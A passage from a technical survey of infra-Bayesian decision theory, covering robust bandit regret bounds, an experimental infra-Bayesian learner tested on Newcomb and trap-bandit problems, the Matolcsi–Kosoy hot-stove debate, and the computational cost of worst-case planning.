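*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* drops the linear assumptions. A hypothesis may assign any credal set to each action, and nature's choice from that set may depend on the past in any way. For linear problems, the new bound grows in proportion to Z instead of Z². The general upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as the number of rounds raised to a power less than 1.

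An "action" in this framework can be a whole policy for one *episode* (a fixed number of steps after which the situation resets), and the observation can be everything that happens during the episode. A hypothesis can then assign outcomes to each policy separately. In the full-box version with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, it can assign $1,000,000 to the policy of leaving the $1,000 and $1,000 to the policy of taking it. The learner can test this because it knows which policy it chose, even if it never sees a full box under the second one. Pseudocausality is no longer necessary, but the number of policies is again a problem unless the hypotheses relate the policies to one another. The model also requires the predictor to respond to the policy for the current episode. If the predictor looks ahead to later episodes, the credal sets must be wide enough to cover whatever it does.

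Appel and Kosoy also obtain a bound for robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions, and T episodes of H steps each. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, regret is at most

H × √(S³ × A × T).

An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). By the same rough estimate, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A ÷ H⁶, or about 1,300 episodes for 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps. Both bounds apply to regret measured against the guaranteed value. Regret measured against the best choice in hindsight would grow exponentially with episode length in some of these problems.

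The algorithm behind the new bound is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve a similar bound. In 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave a polynomial-time learner for a special case of the linear problem. In this case, the arms and outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear in both, and the solutions of the equations must not come too close to being tangent to the ball of outcomes. The learner's regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can improve on that rate. The game with unknown c and k belongs to this special case, since an interval is a one-dimensional ball. But several small generalizations are NP-hard, so a polynomial-time learner for any of them would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast method.

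None of these bounds proves Kosoy's claim for the supra-POMDPs that represent predictors. The bound for Markov decision processes assumes that the agent sees the current state, but in a supra-POMDP the state includes the built-in policy, which the agent cannot see. Treating whole policies as arms avoids this problem, but then the learner can no longer rule out a false prediction by acting against it within an episode.

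## What planning for the worst case costs

An infra-Bayesian agent's guarantees compare its reward with the highest reward it could be sure of under a law. If the worst case never happens, the agent can meet this standard and still earn much less than it could have. In a 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues measured some of this loss by running a small infra-Bayesian program in four experiments. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, in which nothing carries over between rounds except the agent's beliefs.

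### How the program stores its beliefs

The program's belief is a set of distributions, each with the scale and offset that updating requires. This set usually has infinitely many members, but the lowest expected reward is always at one of its corners, so the program stores only the corners.

Each distribution covers whole sequences of future observations, so the program also needs a short way to describe it. For a slot machine, it keeps a list of possible chances of winning, p₁, p₂ and so on, with weights c₁, c₂ and so on. It also counts the pulls N and the wins R. The probability of a particular record is then

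c₁ × p₁ᴿ × (1 − p₁)ᴺ⁻ᴿ + c₂ × p₂ᴿ × (1 − p₂)ᴺ⁻ᴿ + …

Suppose the chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal weights. After two wins in three pulls, the two terms are 0.0315 and 0.0735, so the program assigns probability 0.7 to the higher chance and 0.58 to winning the next pull.

In each round, the program calculates the lowest expected reward for each policy on a list, picks the policy for which this value is highest, and draws an action from it. Unlike Kosoy and Appel's theory, it allows policies that randomize. It passes both the policy and the action to the simulated environment, so a predictor can respond to the policy directly.

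The first experiment confirmed that the program behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when its set contains a single distribution. The other three compare it with rival methods.

### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

In the second box of this version there is either $10 or nothing, and the other box holds $1. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability

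f = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p).

The agent receives $10 whenever the box is full and an extra $1 whenever it takes both, so its average reward is

10f + 1 − p = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

If 20α is greater than 11, which means α is above 0.55, the reward rises with p and the agent should always take one box. If α is below 0.55, it should always take both, and at exactly 0.55 every p earns $5.50. The program chose the best policy on both sides of this threshold.

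The program was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and had a single distribution for each policy, so it had nothing to learn and no worse distribution to plan for. Aryal and colleagues say that it takes one box for the correct reason, whereas evidential decision theory misrepresents the causal structure. The experiment cannot support this distinction, because an evidential decision theorist would compare 10α for one box with 11 − 10α for both and switch at the same accuracy as the program.

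### Two slot machines with unknown chances

The bandit experiment uses the two slot machines from the earlier example. The chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. The program always plays the second machine, as the worst-case rule requires.

Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one corner of the permitted range. Three of the four corners also favour the second arm, and the exception is the corner where the chances are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. An agent certain of that corner always pulls the first arm, and if the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per pull compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian program can lose at most 0.3 per pull, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

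The result therefore shows the danger of being certain of the wrong corner. A Bayesian with a uniform prior avoids that danger too, since it makes the same choice as the program.

The program does not minimize worst-case regret either, if regret means the loss compared with the better arm. An agent that randomly pulls the second arm 62.5% of the time loses at most 0.1875 per pull on average, provided the mechanism sets the chances before the draw. This agent guarantees a reward of only 0.3625, so the worst-case rule excludes it, but a designer who cares about missed opportunities might still prefer it.

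### The trap bandit

The last experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. That is the whole problem in a safe world, but in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000.

The infra-Bayesian program gives equal weight to the two ways of assigning the arms but assigns no weights to safe and risky worlds, so it assumes whichever world is worse. The Bayesian agents start with a specific probability that the world is risky. The "greedy" ones choose the arm that currently looks best, and the other Bayesian agents use Thompson sampling.

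| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Credence in a risky world at the start | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
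| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3, so a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian program pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

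It does this because a win suggests that the arm is the better one, and in the worst case the better arm is the trap. After a win, the program therefore switches to the other arm. That arm has no trap in either kind of world, so pulling it provides no evidence that the world is safe, and the program keeps losing 0.4 per pull until the run ends. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret in their experiments grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

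The Bayesian agent with the bad prior appears to keep pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe. A loss of 1,000 is impossible in a safe world, so one catastrophe is enough to correct the agent's prior, but only after the agent has taken that loss.

A greedy Bayesian avoids the better arm whenever its credence in a risky world is above 4%, because at credence r it values the better arm at 0.7 − 10r and the worse one at 0.3. A Bayesian that began with even odds would therefore have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian program in both settings. The 609.6 comes from an agent that started at 1% when the true figure was 99%. Aryal and colleagues did not test the opposite mistake, a credence of 99% when only 1% of worlds are risky, but an agent that made it should make the same choices as the infra-Bayesian program and lose the same 39.6.

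The comparison shows that the worst-case rule protects an agent whose designers would otherwise have badly underestimated a danger, but not that it beats Bayesian agents in general. Over 100 pulls, a cautious agent loses about 40 in a safe world and a bold one can lose 960 in a risky world. Caution therefore does better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky, but the program is cautious even when the percentage is lower.

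### When the worst case leaves choices open

If a law allows anything to happen, a sensible policy and a wasteful one can have equally bad worst cases. In an example from Kosoy, the agent makes an observation each round, losing nothing if it is good and 1 if it is bad. It then takes action a, which loses nothing, or action b, which loses 0.1. The worst case for "always take a" is a bad observation in every round. The policy "take b after a good observation and a otherwise" has the same worst case, because a good observation followed by b still loses less than a bad observation followed by a. The worst-case rule therefore allows a patient agent to lose 0.1 needlessly after every good observation.

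Learning does not necessarily remove such policies. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, describes an agent that can touch a hot stove for a loss of 1. Each bad observation brings a loss of 10, and touching the stove has no effect on these observations. Each of the agent's laws specifies a range for the chance of a bad observation, which is the same in every round. One possible policy is to touch the stove as long as good and bad observations have alternated perfectly, and never touch it after that.

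If a law keeps the chance of a bad observation below 99%, a long alternation is very unlikely, and the agent soon stops touching the stove. If a law allows a higher chance, the worst case is a bad observation in nearly every round, with a loss of about 10 per round. The alternating sequence is never the worst case, because the agent loses only 5 per round on average, plus 1 for touching the stove. The policy has low regret against every law in the class, but in a world that alternates, the agent burns its hand in every round. The guarantee still holds there because the agent loses 6 per round, less than the 10 allowed by the law.

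More detailed laws can rule this out without describing the world completely. Suppose bad observations come in exactly those rounds whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is about 60.8% of rounds. A simple law specifies only that rounds divisible by 4 or 9 are good. This leaves two thirds of the rounds open, so an agent that never touches the stove loses at most 6.67 a round under it. A policy of touching the stove whenever the observations fit the full pattern would lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08. Its regret against the law is at least 0.41 a round, so an agent that learns the law must give up that policy. The law leaves some of the agent's good luck unexplained, but that part amounts to only 0.59 a round, less than the 1 lost to burns.

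Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory but probably still needs a very broad class of very detailed laws. He also considers a shortcut, a law that caps the average loss from everything apart from the stove. Such a law has to specify the period it averages over. If it requires 35 good observations in every 100 rounds, a world where runs of good and bad observations keep getting longer will violate it. If it covers the agent's whole life, it has to depend on the discount rate γ, but learnability requires laws that stay the same as γ approaches 1. Otherwise the class could include a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, and the agent could test that law only by getting burned for half its life.

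Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove in order to explore. Under some hypotheses, touching it is occasionally useful, and an agent that never tests them cannot learn. The first people to experiment with chemicals may have looked equally foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent has already finished exploring. It has learned that the stove burns, and it loses its guarantee of avoiding the stove only because something unrelated went well.

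Kosoy accepted that low regret does not rule this out, but thought a natural algorithm would behave better. It would pick a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follow a sensible best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis gave a reason to. She then tried a stricter requirement, under which the agent's policy must approach one that remains best when a little noise is added to the true law. She withdrew it because two laws, one more detailed than the other, can both be true even though no policy is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

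This reply explains why an agent would burn its hand occasionally, but not why it would do so every round. Ruling out an agent that burns its hand every round requires either more detailed laws or a standard stronger than low regret. Kosoy's exchange with Matolcsi did not produce such a standard.

### Who chooses the set

Aryal and colleagues argue that a Bayesian in the bandit experiment has to add a prior that the stated ranges do not provide. An infra-Bayesian agent needs no such prior, but someone still has to provide the ranges. In the trap bandit, if the designers let the chance of a risky world be anything from zero to u, the lowest expected payoff of the better arm is 0.7 − 10u. The agent avoids that arm if u is above 4%, so raising u from 3% to 5% changes its choice. The same threshold applies to a Bayesian's prior, so choosing the range can require as much judgement as choosing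 a prior.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that averaging over the set instead of taking its worst member brings back the Bayesian setting and its limited guarantees. Her agents also give weights to many laws, so they can accept a bet because of a precise law such as "the world is safe", even if they would reject it under a vaguer one.

The weights themselves can cause trouble. Matolcsi imagines that the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising 1,000 good observations if the agent keeps touching the stove until round 1,000. The promise is false, and a new message repeats the offer for round 10,000. If the agent's prior favours laws under which such messages are true, and gives very little weight to any other law that would produce them, the agent may keep complying for a substantial part of its life. A Bayesian with a similar prior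 makes the same mistake. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might protect both agents, since a law under which the messages are true is no simpler than one under which they are false.

### Adding a constant to every loss

Adding the same amount to every loss changes nothing in most decision theories, but under disambiguative decision theory (DDT) it makes missing probability more valuable. If a branch keeps only a share m of its probability, adding c to every loss raises the branch's total by only c × m, so a different branch can become the worst case.

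The three-button problem shows how this changes DDT's advice. Button C always pays $3, and A and B each pay $4 if the predictor expects the agent to press the same button on the other side of the coin. With a loss of (4 − payoff) ÷ 4, the scores in a single round are as follows.

| Policy | Correct prediction | Worst false prediction | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press A | c | 0.5 × (1 + c) | 0.5 | 1 |
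| Always press C | 0.25 + c | 0.5 × (0.25 + c) | 0.25 | 1.25 |

DDT recommends C when c is zero but switches to A, the better choice, once c is above 0.5, even though the buttons, the coin and the predictor are unchanged.

Only the value of a contradiction has changed. When c is 0.5, a contradiction counts as $2 better than the best real payoff, and the decision problem does not determine how large c should be.

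Kosoy calls this an odd property and suspects that it is an unavoidable result of learning, where bounds on losses matter, but she has not yet given the argument. One possible reason is that regret bounds can scale with the largest possible loss. If c is 99, real losses run from 99 to 100 and a contradiction still has a loss of 0, so a regret bound proportional to the largest possible loss becomes 100 times as large. If average regret falls as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, the agent needs 10,000 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. A larger constant exposes false predictions sooner but can slow learning.

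Idealized DDT, in which c grows without limit, removes this dependence. The idealized score is 0 for pressing A and 0.25 for pressing C, so the agent presses A even in a single round. But idealized DDT has the abrupt jumps that led Kosoy to reject it for learning.

### How hard the calculations are

The program stores only corners, which works well for small problems, but combining hypotheses with weights can create many new corners. Each corner of the combined set comes from choosing one corner of every hypothesis, so ten hypotheses with two corners each can produce up to 1,024 corners. The program can also rely on counts of wins and pulls only because the order of results does not matter. When order does matter, an agent with two actions and two observations has about 1.1 trillion possible histories after 20 steps. Aryal and colleagues leave larger hypothesis classes, continuous states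 and decisions over several steps to later work.

Bayesian agents face similar difficulties. Finding the best policy in an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process is PSPACE-hard, at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Kosoy regards this difficulty as separate from the philosophical questions that predictors raise. Matolcsi notes that the exact best policy for a prior is usually too hard to compute in either theory, so researchers prefer theorems that apply to every policy with low regret. This makes the stove problem more serious, because those theorems also apply to the policies that waste money or burn the agent's hand.

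Kosoy responds to the complaint that the agent needs too many detailed laws by arguing that a prior can plausibly be both rich and practical to compute. A version of Solomonoff's prior that favours short programs and limits their computing resources would almost meet both requirements. It is impractical only if, as is widely believed in computer science, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. She adds that deep learning uses simple algorithms and works well in many fields, which suggests that some such prior exists. An agent could also represent hypotheses symbolically and reason about them without running each one, as people seem to do.

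An infra-Bayesian agent has to find useful patterns in data and also find the worst case over every possibility its laws allow. Deep learning shows that one method can find patterns in many kinds of data, but this is weak evidence that an agent can find the worst case efficiently. Research on robust bandits gives more direct evidence that this can be hard. One family of these problems has a fast learner, but several small extensions of that family are NP-hard.
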